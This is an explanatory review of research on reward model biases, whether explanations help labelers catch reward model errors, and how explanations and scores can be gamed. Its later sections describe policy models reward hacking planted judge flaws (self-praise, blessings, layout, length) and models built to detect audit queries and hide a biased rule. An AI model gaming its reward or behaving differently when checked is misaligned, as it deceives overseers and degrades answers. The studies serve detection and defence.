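The last habit is the hardest to judge. The user had said that results vary by about 2 points between runs, so an honest answer could well include a range, but nothing in the question supports "80–90% confidence". A labeler who learned to distrust all stated uncertainty would be overcorrecting, and might also mispredict the next reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, all five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". A vague hedge may affect scores quite differently from a precise-looking percentage.

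To train the habits away, He and colleagues had GPT-4o insert them into responses that people had already rejected. They then used GPT-4o to check the pairs and kept only those in which the preferred response was still better. This left 528 to 811 pairs for each reward model, which they mixed with an equal amount of ordinary preference data. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same total amount of data, all of it ordinary.

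| Reward model | Version | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
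| | Targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The first two tests measure resistance to superficial tricks, and the third measures general judgment. On RewardHackBench, more than half of each model's gain came from extra training of any kind. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 4 to 5 points beyond the control for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork, the strongest model at the start, barely improved on either benchmark. General judgment changed little, though RM-Mistral lost about a point.

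These gains are decent evidence that the habits were real, since training against imaginary habits should do no better than the control. But the gains are evidence for the habits as a group and don't show that each description is right.

### From one pair to the next

A preference that holds for one kind of question may disappear for another. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that a leading Skywork reward model strongly favored lists when people asked how to do everyday tasks, but not across a broad mix of prompts. They used three rewriters from different companies, which are less likely to share side effects. Of the 17 candidate biases that passed a first round of statistical checks, 10 held up on new prompts, meaning the reward model favored the trait while an AI judge disfavored it.

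A description can also be accurate but too narrow. On questions about made-up events, the search found that the Skywork model gave higher scores to responses with a quotation from a named official. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then tested invented details in general, which raised the score by 2.5 points on average. A labeler told to look for fake quotations would have missed other invented details, such as fake dates.

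The fairest test of prediction uses responses that the explanation's author never saw. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of ARGO, OpenAI's rubric method. ARGO's AI judge agreed with one reward model on about 76% of new pairs of responses. That is lower than RewardExplainer's 92%, but the task was harder because the rubric's author had not seen those pairs.

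Some of the 76% would have happened without a rubric, because a capable judge and a reward model will often both rank the better answer higher. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without an explanation, and finds that language models' explanations of their own behavior help with prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design with both people and AI judges. But an ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so it can't produce such explanations.

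Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied a stricter version of this test to language models. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many edits of this kind and asked a strong AI model to predict which ones changed a model's behavior.

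Tools that read the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the predictor's performance over using the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited concept and the resulting behavior, but almost never a causal link between them. A list of a reward model's active features may therefore not be enough to predict its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues also note that someone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect. For a reward model, this requires computing only one new score.

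Predicting scores matters more when there are too many cases to test individually. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) studied this in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, using a simple simulation where an agent rescues people from a burning building. Their reward model scored sequences of actions instead of text. Each explanation showed a stretch of the agent's behavior, an alternative from the same starting point, and the average reward for each.

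To test how much could be learned from the explanations, Wehner and colleagues trained a small neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in for a human, then had it predict the rewards for new sequences. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards. The network learned much more from carefully chosen alternatives than from random ones, and it learned most when the two rewards were far apart. Keeping the explanations short didn't clearly help the network, but they caution that this may not hold for people, who can compare only a few features at a time. A labeler is also unlikely to study 800 examples before starting work.

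## Do explanations help labelers catch a model's mistakes?

The network in that simulation used each explanation as data to learn from, but people also take an explanation as a reason to agree. People shown an AI's verdict with its reasons have tended to follow the verdict more often, including when it was wrong. Showing them quoted evidence without a verdict has worked better, though the benefit disappeared once raters had more practice.

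No published trial has tested reason codes with labelers, so the evidence comes from studies of people who checked facts, graded tutors, coded interviews or compared chatbot responses. Some of those tasks are much closer to a labeler's job than others.

### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Over-reliance means following a model's wrong advice and doing worse than one would have alone. Under-reliance means getting a case wrong even though the model's advice was right. An explanation can increase one and reduce the other, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

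Suppose a labeler checks 100 of a reward model's verdicts, 80 of which are right. In this invented case, explanations change which mistakes the labeler makes but not how many.

| | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts caught (of 20) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| With explanations | 76 | 8 | 84 |

With explanations, the labeler misses 12 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 6, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect. The developer pays the labeler to catch those mistakes, since the model's own verdicts on the other 80 are already correct. A labeler who approved every verdict without reading it would still be right 80% of the time.

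### Evidence, reasons and verdicts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed comparison of what to show raters. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users, and had specially trained raters establish which were accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted what it found, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed.

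The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while ordinary raters working alone judged 75.1% correctly. People could therefore help most where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and raters working alone did better.

The researchers then recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the results on the 280 uncertain sentences for the unaided group and two of the others.

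| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the overall figure and the share of sentences the AI got right. Unaided accuracy is 69.3% in one of the paper's charts but 67.3% in the appendix, and the appendix figure fits the breakdown.

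Showing raters evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but raters then did far worse on its mistakes than people who had no help. These effects nearly canceled out, so the fuller display made no significant difference overall.

Showing raters a verdict alone did no statistically clear harm, and neither did showing them reasoning without a verdict. Raters clearly over-relied when they saw the verdict with either the reasoning and evidence or just a confidence score. The gap between clear and unclear results was narrow in some of these comparisons, so they don't establish that a verdict alone is safe. "A is better, because of length" also combines a verdict with other information, so the result should worry anyone designing a screen that shows such explanations.

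The usual remedies didn't help much. The researchers warned raters in several places that the AI could mislead them, and offered some raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than that.

By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing raters quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy. Raters who saw everything, including the confidence score, were less accurate, at 70.0%. Labelers who do this work every day are probably more like the practiced raters than the beginners.

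People can use a web search to check whether a sentence is true, but many of a reward model's judgments depend partly on taste. Jain and colleagues also tested the cases where their AI was least reliable. When a reward model is confident and usually right, following its reasons would do less damage on average, but labelers would presumably be even less likely to notice its mistakes.

### Written reasons and highlighted words

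For text responses, the closest equivalent to a list of top factors may be highlighting the words that counted. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared highlighting with written reasons. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. According to the guidelines, effective praise names what the student did and credits effort over talent.

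Each person judged 20 pieces of praise under each of five displays. Four of the displays included GPT-4's verdict, which the researchers arranged to be right 16 times out of 20. The table averages the results for tutors and non-tutors.

| What people saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
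| Verdict and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Verdict and both | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Chen and colleagues count every error in the first column of figures as over-reliance, but the cases were hard, and people got 53% of them wrong even without AI. Seeing the AI's verdict caused most of the remaining errors, and written reasons added to them. Highlighting made no significant difference to either kind of mistake.

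Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the verdict alone. Both roughly doubled the time people spent on each case, from about 6 seconds to 11 or 12. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%, better than any group did.

When participants saw only the AI's verdict, tutors missed 66% of its errors, while other participants missed 76%. But tutors also rejected more of its correct verdicts (21% against 13%). When participants also saw written reasons, tutors missed 75% of the errors, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. So a developer can't assume that hiring experts will protect against persuasive explanations.

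This task is closer to checking a reward model than fact-checking is, because people judged the quality of a short text with an AI's verdict in front of them. However, they saw one response at a time, not two. The researchers also produced the highlights by asking GPT-4 to mark the words that met the guidelines, so nobody knows whether those words led to its verdict.

Evidence on listing top factors for other kinds of data is no more encouraging. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier studies found that neither lists of a model's important features nor numerical confidence scores reliably help people judge when to trust the model, and both can make over-reliance worse. The sigmoid makes it easy to add a probability to every verdict, which gives labelers important information when the probability is 51% but may lead them to stop reading when it is 95%.

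### Answering before seeing the verdict

People may also handle evidence differently once they know the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each. Few of the freelancers could rely on what they already knew, because the questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

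For each question, the freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, along with its reasoning. The researchers had described GPT-4 as correct most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Finally, the freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a new estimate.

Participants' own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second group of freelancers, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not the claim settled the question. A labeler could similarly confirm that response A is well organized and then approve the verdict that A is better.

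Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its own answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Legal, medical and language experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help a non-expert, so better lists might have helped.

Ten more freelancers did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the AI's answers may have brought the scores of strong and weak researchers closer together. That would be a problem for developers who take a majority vote among labelers, because voting works best when labelers make different mistakes.

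One possible remedy is to have labelers choose before they see the AI's verdict. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized test of this with trainee teachers. When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it before answering had 42% lower odds of answering correctly than trainees with no AI. That would lower a 70% chance of answering correctly to about 57%. Trainees who answered first and then saw the same advice did about as well as those with no AI, and were less overconfident than those who saw the advice first. Part of the benefit may have come from going over each question twice.

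Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also gave an estimate first, but it didn't protect them, probably because they had little basis for an opinion. Their first estimates gave the correct answer a probability of only about 53% on average, so they had no real view to defend, whereas the trainees probably did. Answering first should therefore help a labeler who can tell which of two emails sounds more polite much more than one who is comparing two answers about surgery.

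Experts who do have opinions can still defer to an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They varied whether the mark was too harsh or too generous, and whether it was attributed to a person or an AI. According to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, the experts accepted overly harsh marks more often when they believed an AI had given them.

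Checking a reward model is very similar to correcting someone else's score. In this experiment, the name of the source alone changed how people corrected the score. An interface that displays "the reward model preferred A" may therefore affect the labeler before it gives any reason.

### Showing arguments for both answers

If reasons for the AI's answer make people agree with it, adding reasons for the other answer might offset this effect. Recchia and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment in which 192 participants discussed similar questions with an older OpenAI model that was right on three out of four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

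People who read the arguments were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. The arguments had no clear effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% for the group that read them, 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone.

Jain and colleagues also tested a debate display, in which their AI argued both that a sentence was accurate and that it wasn't. Raters didn't over-rely on it, but it didn't help them either. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and many raters may have ignored it. Other studies they review found that contrasting explanations reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

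Two-sided arguments can also blur a distinction people would otherwise see clearly. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the expected answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote an argument for this answer (bedrooms are quiet and private) and one against it (many people share a bedroom).

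The table shows how much the average rating changed when people saw these arguments. Each cell has one figure for questions about social situations and one for general common sense.

| Arguments shown | Change for right answers | Change for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

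Without arguments, people rated right answers about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.9 points higher on the general questions. After they read both arguments, the gaps shrank to about 1.0 and 1.5, so people could still tell the answers apart, but less easily.

An argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument that an obvious answer is plausible makes readers wonder why it needs defending. A labeler could react the same way to a reason for preferring a clearly better response.

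The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, so some of the change may be due to the people and not the arguments. But rating plausibility is like rating responses in that answers are better or worse rather than true or false. The questions also require no special training, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the change.

An itemized breakdown of a reward model's score is also two-sided, since it lists what counted for A and for B. It is much shorter than a debate and uses numbers instead of arguments. We don't yet know whether labelers would find it clearer or just ignore it.

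### Judgments without a right answer

Researchers can easily measure over-reliance when they know the right answer, but with matters of taste or interpretation they can only see that people's labels have changed. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much the labels changed, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

Most of the annotators read quotes from New Yorkers discussing COVID vaccines and the help available in their communities. They chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "getting back to normal". Five people labeled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, without any reasons.

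The annotators' majority vote included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked when annotators saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they did, depending on the display. Annotators still accepted most of the suggestions when the display said they came from AI. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed the apparent findings. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated, with 4 cases. In the labels from people who saw the suggestions, it was tied for second most common, with 19 cases.

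Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer might when testing a model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed labels and unnecessary ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

A reward model would get the same kind of boost if a developer tested it against labels from people who had seen its verdicts. Agreement between labelers, which developers often treat as a sign of quality, would probably rise too. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the interface pre-highlighted those labels. A developer could therefore mistake over-reliance for a better model and more careful labelers.

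Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than the labels people chose alone, since the annotators weren't experts and often disagreed. But developers collect preference labels to learn what people think, so a label that mostly repeats the reward model's output isn't much use to them, even if that output is reasonable.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a task almost identical to ordinary labeling. Fifty people read prompts with two AI responses, picked the better response and explained their choice on a second page. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had picked.

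People failed to report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their switches. Psychologists call this choice blindness. They first demonstrated it with photographs of faces, where people were about as likely to defend choices they hadn't made.

For a prompt about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose a response about the planet Venus being associated with the devil. The second page showed a different response, which stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this response for being specific and accurate, and for including the detail that only the sun and moon outshine the planet.

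The 91% doesn't mean that people chose at random. The second page showed only one response, without its A or B label, so participants had to remember the text to notice a switch. Some may have noticed and said nothing. About 40% showed some awareness of the switches, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterward, and some wrote justifications that fit their original choice better than the response shown.

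Still, the explanations for switched responses were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write. A developer therefore can't tell from a fluent explanation whether the labeler really had that reason. The same is true when a labeler approves a reward model's verdict and then justifies it in writing.

Wu also measured how bad labels affect a reward model by randomly reversing some of the labels in a training set. Reversing 10% of them lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, a change that few developers would notice. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. In a small model, it fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and in a larger one, when about 33% were.

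Reversing the labels on close pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number on easy pairs. Labelers are also most likely to want help with close pairs, and a persuasive reason could change their minds most easily there.

As the labels got worse, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length also rose, from about 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when Wu had reversed half of them. So if labelers approve too many bad verdicts, the next reward model could have a stronger length bias, which is one of the faults the labelers were supposed to catch.

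Over-reliance might do more harm than these random reversals. Random mistakes partly cancel out across thousands of labels, but labelers who over-rely on a reward model would all repeat the model's mistakes, and the next model trained on their labels would learn those mistakes as human preferences.

### Reasons that are easy to check

The main contrary evidence comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance. As Jain and colleagues summarize this view, people who accept an AI's answer are often acting sensibly, because checking takes effort that may not seem worthwhile when the AI is usually right. An explanation that makes checking easier should then lead people to check more often.

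This fits several of the results. Quoted evidence let the beginners in Jain and colleagues' study check a sentence without finding sources themselves, and it was the only display that clearly helped them. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had to check claims about surgery or Lojban grammar, which was hard even with 20 minutes and an internet connection. The results on pay fit less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they were paid more for accuracy, but the bonus in Jain and colleagues' study had no such effect.

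The format of an explanation can also make checking easier or harder, and people aren't good at telling which formats help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, trivia and logic problems and present its reasoning in six formats. They put a single mistake into some of the solutions and asked 50 people to find it. These are the results for four of the formats.

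| Format of the reasoning | Chose it as the best overall | Located the mistake | Reported a mistake in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

People liked the format with a plan best, but they found far more of the mistakes in plain steps. They also named the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, although it led to the most false alarms. Each person judged only one solution in each format, so a few people's answers may account for the differences in false alarms. The differences in locating mistakes are larger and harder to dismiss. A developer should test a format by planting mistakes and checking whether labelers find them, rather than asking which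 format they prefer.

This experiment is most relevant to reward models that write a critique before they give a verdict, because a labeler can read the critique step by step.

Labelers can usually check very easily whether a reason code describes a response accurately. If the screen shows "length", they can see at a glance that response A is longer, but that doesn't establish whether A is better. An easy check helps only when the property being checked determines which response is better. Counting characters was useful for the Tips ads, but confirming that the equation's solution had numbered steps wouldn't have revealed that the solution was wrong.

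Most of the explanations in these experiments also differed from faithful reason codes because language models wrote them, using the sort of reasons a person might give for the same answer. A faithful reason code for a biased reward model could instead be "length, +0.14". Seeing that might make a labeler doubt a verdict they would have accepted after reading a paragraph of sensible reasons. It might also lead them to reject good long answers, which would replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

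If the interface shows "thoroughness" instead, the reason becomes much more like the written ones that people followed too readily. None of the experiments described here compared an honest but unattractive reason with a flattering one for the same verdict, or tested counterfactuals.

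## Can these explanations be gamed?

Labelers may see a flattering reason such as "thoroughness" because someone worded an explanation carelessly, but sometimes the wording is deliberate. A lender or developer can make a biased model's explanations look innocent. The party being judged can use a disclosed reason to raise its score without improving. If developers keep whichever explanations labelers approve of, they may end up with the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. Researchers have built working examples of disguised explanations and gamed scores, but there is less evidence about what happens when developers select explanations by approval.

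### A model that recognizes the test

SHAP and LIME explain a decision by altering a person's record and checking how the model's output changes. Many of the altered records look odd, like the applicant with a large overdue amount but no overdue accounts. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this oddness to disguise models that discriminated completely.

Each disguised model contained a biased rule that used only race or gender, an innocent rule that used something else, and a detector trained to tell real records from altered ones. The model applied the biased rule to records that looked real and the innocent rule to the rest. Real people therefore got biased decisions, while the explanation tool mostly received decisions from the innocent rule.

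The table shows how often race or gender was no longer ranked as the most important feature, even though it was the only feature the biased rule used.

| Records | Hidden basis | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions matching the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

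The models built to fool SHAP discriminated less consistently than their owner wanted, because the detector sometimes misclassified a real person's record as altered and applied the innocent rule. The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule every time.

Changing LIME's settings didn't expose the bias, but switching to a different tool could. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although some built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME. An auditor using a tool that the model's owner didn't expect is therefore more likely to find a hidden bias.

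These experiments used tables of data, but reward models score text. A detector could probably easily spot a response with a word deleted or a blank marker in the middle. A fluent rewrite of the kind Jiang and colleagues used should be harder to tell from an ordinary response.

### An easier route for one group

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, hid a route that made approval easier for one group. Many programs search for a counterfactual by starting from the applicant's record and changing it in small steps that bring approval closer. Small differences in the starting record can change the result.

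The researchers trained neural networks to exploit this. A search from anyone's true record ended at a distant counterfactual, while a search from a slightly altered record ended at a much nearer one. In their example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough. A dishonest lender could make that change only for men, giving them easier demands, while an auditor who used the true records would see similar demands for men and women.

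The next table gives the average total change an applicant would need to make to obtain recourse. The rows use different units. The disadvantaged groups were women in the loan data and mostly Black communities in the crime data.

| Data and search program | Disadvantaged group | Favored group | Favored group after the small alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans, DiCE | 6.3 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| US communities, Wachter | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |

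The alteration reduced the size of the changes needed for recourse by a factor of roughly 2 to 20 across four search programs. The manipulated models were almost as accurate as normal ones, so their accuracy wouldn't have revealed the manipulation.

Slack and colleagues tested three safeguards on the communities data. Starting the search from a randomly shifted record cut the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, but the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Letting the search change fewer features also weakened the attack, with little loss of accuracy. A model with a quarter of the parameters was harder to manipulate too, but its accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. The attack assumes that the owner knows which search program the auditor will use, so keeping the program secret might help, although regulators often publish their tests.

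### Choosing among honest explanations

A lender may be able to game these explanations without deceiving anyone. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that it can pick the explanation it likes from many defensible ones. The lender chooses the explanation tool, its settings, the model and the reference data, and each choice can change the reasons given.

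In the German loan data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals. In a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations for the same patient could be quite different even when the predictions matched. A lender with two equally accurate models could use the one whose reasons are harder to challenge.

The argument depends on whether a complex model has a single true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues think the model doesn't have one, so nobody can prove that the lender chose the wrong reason. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a credit notice still rules out some choices.

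Reading the source code should expose a planted detector, since a legitimate credit model doesn't need one, though it won't help against a lender that chose a respectable tool with sensible settings because it liked the results. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against the attack on SHAP and LIME, but making a tool harder to fool doesn't stop a lender from choosing a different one.

Being able to query the model is more useful, mainly because the examiner then doesn't need the lender's explanations. Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner with this access to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. Comparing the decisions for real defendants of different races would have exposed the disguised models, whatever SHAP reported. Such tests can't settle every legal question, and on a large system they take a lot of staff and money.

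Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to situations where the two sides want different things. They think the same tools can help engineers debug their own model. Labelers and developers usually want the same thing, because neither benefits from bad verdicts. Their interests could diverge if a team needed good audit results before a launch, or if a vendor earned more when its labelers agreed with the model. A developer could remove much of the doubt about the explanations by letting labelers edit a response and see its new score.

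### Gaming or improvement?

Applicants who learn why a lender refused them may change their behavior. Researchers call the study of such reactions strategic classification. In the usual model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a), which is the score they would get minus the effort or expense of making the change. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), this research has usually assumed that changing the features doesn't change the true outcome. Under that assumption, any change that raises an applicant's score is gaming.

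Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) drop that assumption in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They say that a decision rule encourages improvement if people's reactions to it raise, on average, the quality it is meant to measure, and that it encourages gaming otherwise.

Their example is a software company that favors applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who do more of it will improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions will raise an applicant's score but not their skill. Past applications could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

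Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving this causal problem. Suppose a program always finds such a rule or correctly reports that none exists. It is told that skill is the quality to improve and that applicants can change only their open-source work. The program will find a rule if the work builds skill, and will report that none exists if skill merely leads to the work. Its answer therefore shows whether the work causes skill or skill causes the work, which records alone generally can't show. The proof assumes that there is always some change to a cause that improves its effect.

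Good incentives are still possible under the theorem, because experiments can reveal causes. The theorem also allows a rule to use factors that aren't causes. For example, an exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding high scores encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to get one, and gaming if cheating is easier.

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it favors changes that raise the score most for the effort, even though the policy model doesn't calculate this. In the invented reward model, raising correctness by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the score, and raising length by 0.1 adds only 0.02. But if correctness is five times as hard to raise, the same effort adds twice as much to the score when it goes into length.

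The longer answers count as gaming if the added text doesn't make them better. A developer can test this much more easily than a lender can experiment on borrowers. The developer can ask people to compare longer and shorter versions of the same answers without seeing the scores.

### Planting a flaw in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins or which flaw in the judge caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by introducing the flaw themselves. One AI judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge added a bonus if the response contained certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout.

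Researchers trained a small policy model, Qwen3-4B, on either health questions or instruction-following tasks, with one planted preference in each run. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the combined score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 training steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the rewarded feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

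| Task | Planted preference | Early odds ratio | Step when hacking began | Step named by the detection agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

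Hacking tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared in good answers. This is a problem for labelers, because such a feature also sounds like a good reason. They would probably object to "praises itself" much sooner than to "well organized".

The hacking spread faster when the policy model could produce the feature more easily. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model produced the special layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The model was also slowest to exploit the layout preference after discovering it.

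The hacking made the policy model worse on a health benchmark. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted preference, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The last column of the table comes from an AI agent that looked for hacking in the training logs. It could see the prompts, responses, rubrics and combined scores, but not the bonus or the separate rubric score. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it had started. The best version of the agent found all six cases, and its estimates of when the shortcut started were off by an average of 20 steps.

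Simpler monitors that examined each training step separately missed three of the six, and giving them the scores didn't help them find more. A labeler who checks one verdict at a time has much the same problem, because a single response with a blessing in it looks harmless. An auditor who compares responses from different stages of training has a better chance of noticing the pattern. But every run used the same small policy model and had only one planted preference. Real judges have many flaws at once, which would make the pattern harder to find.

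### True reasons and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied flaws that nobody had planted. They trained policy models on medical and science questions and had an AI "verifier" decide which rubric criteria each answer met. Three stronger AI models then checked the verifier's decisions.

With a weak verifier, the policy model increasingly received undeserved credit. Among the medical criteria the verifier marked as newly met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. The verifier often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or covered the right topic without making the required point. With a stronger verifier, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%.

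A labeler could catch such errors by checking each credited criterion against the answer, but training with the stronger verifier revealed a problem that this check would miss. The three models compared medical answers from before and after that training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

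On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for being verifiably correct or leaving something out. They haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline, and AI models supplied all the quality ratings.

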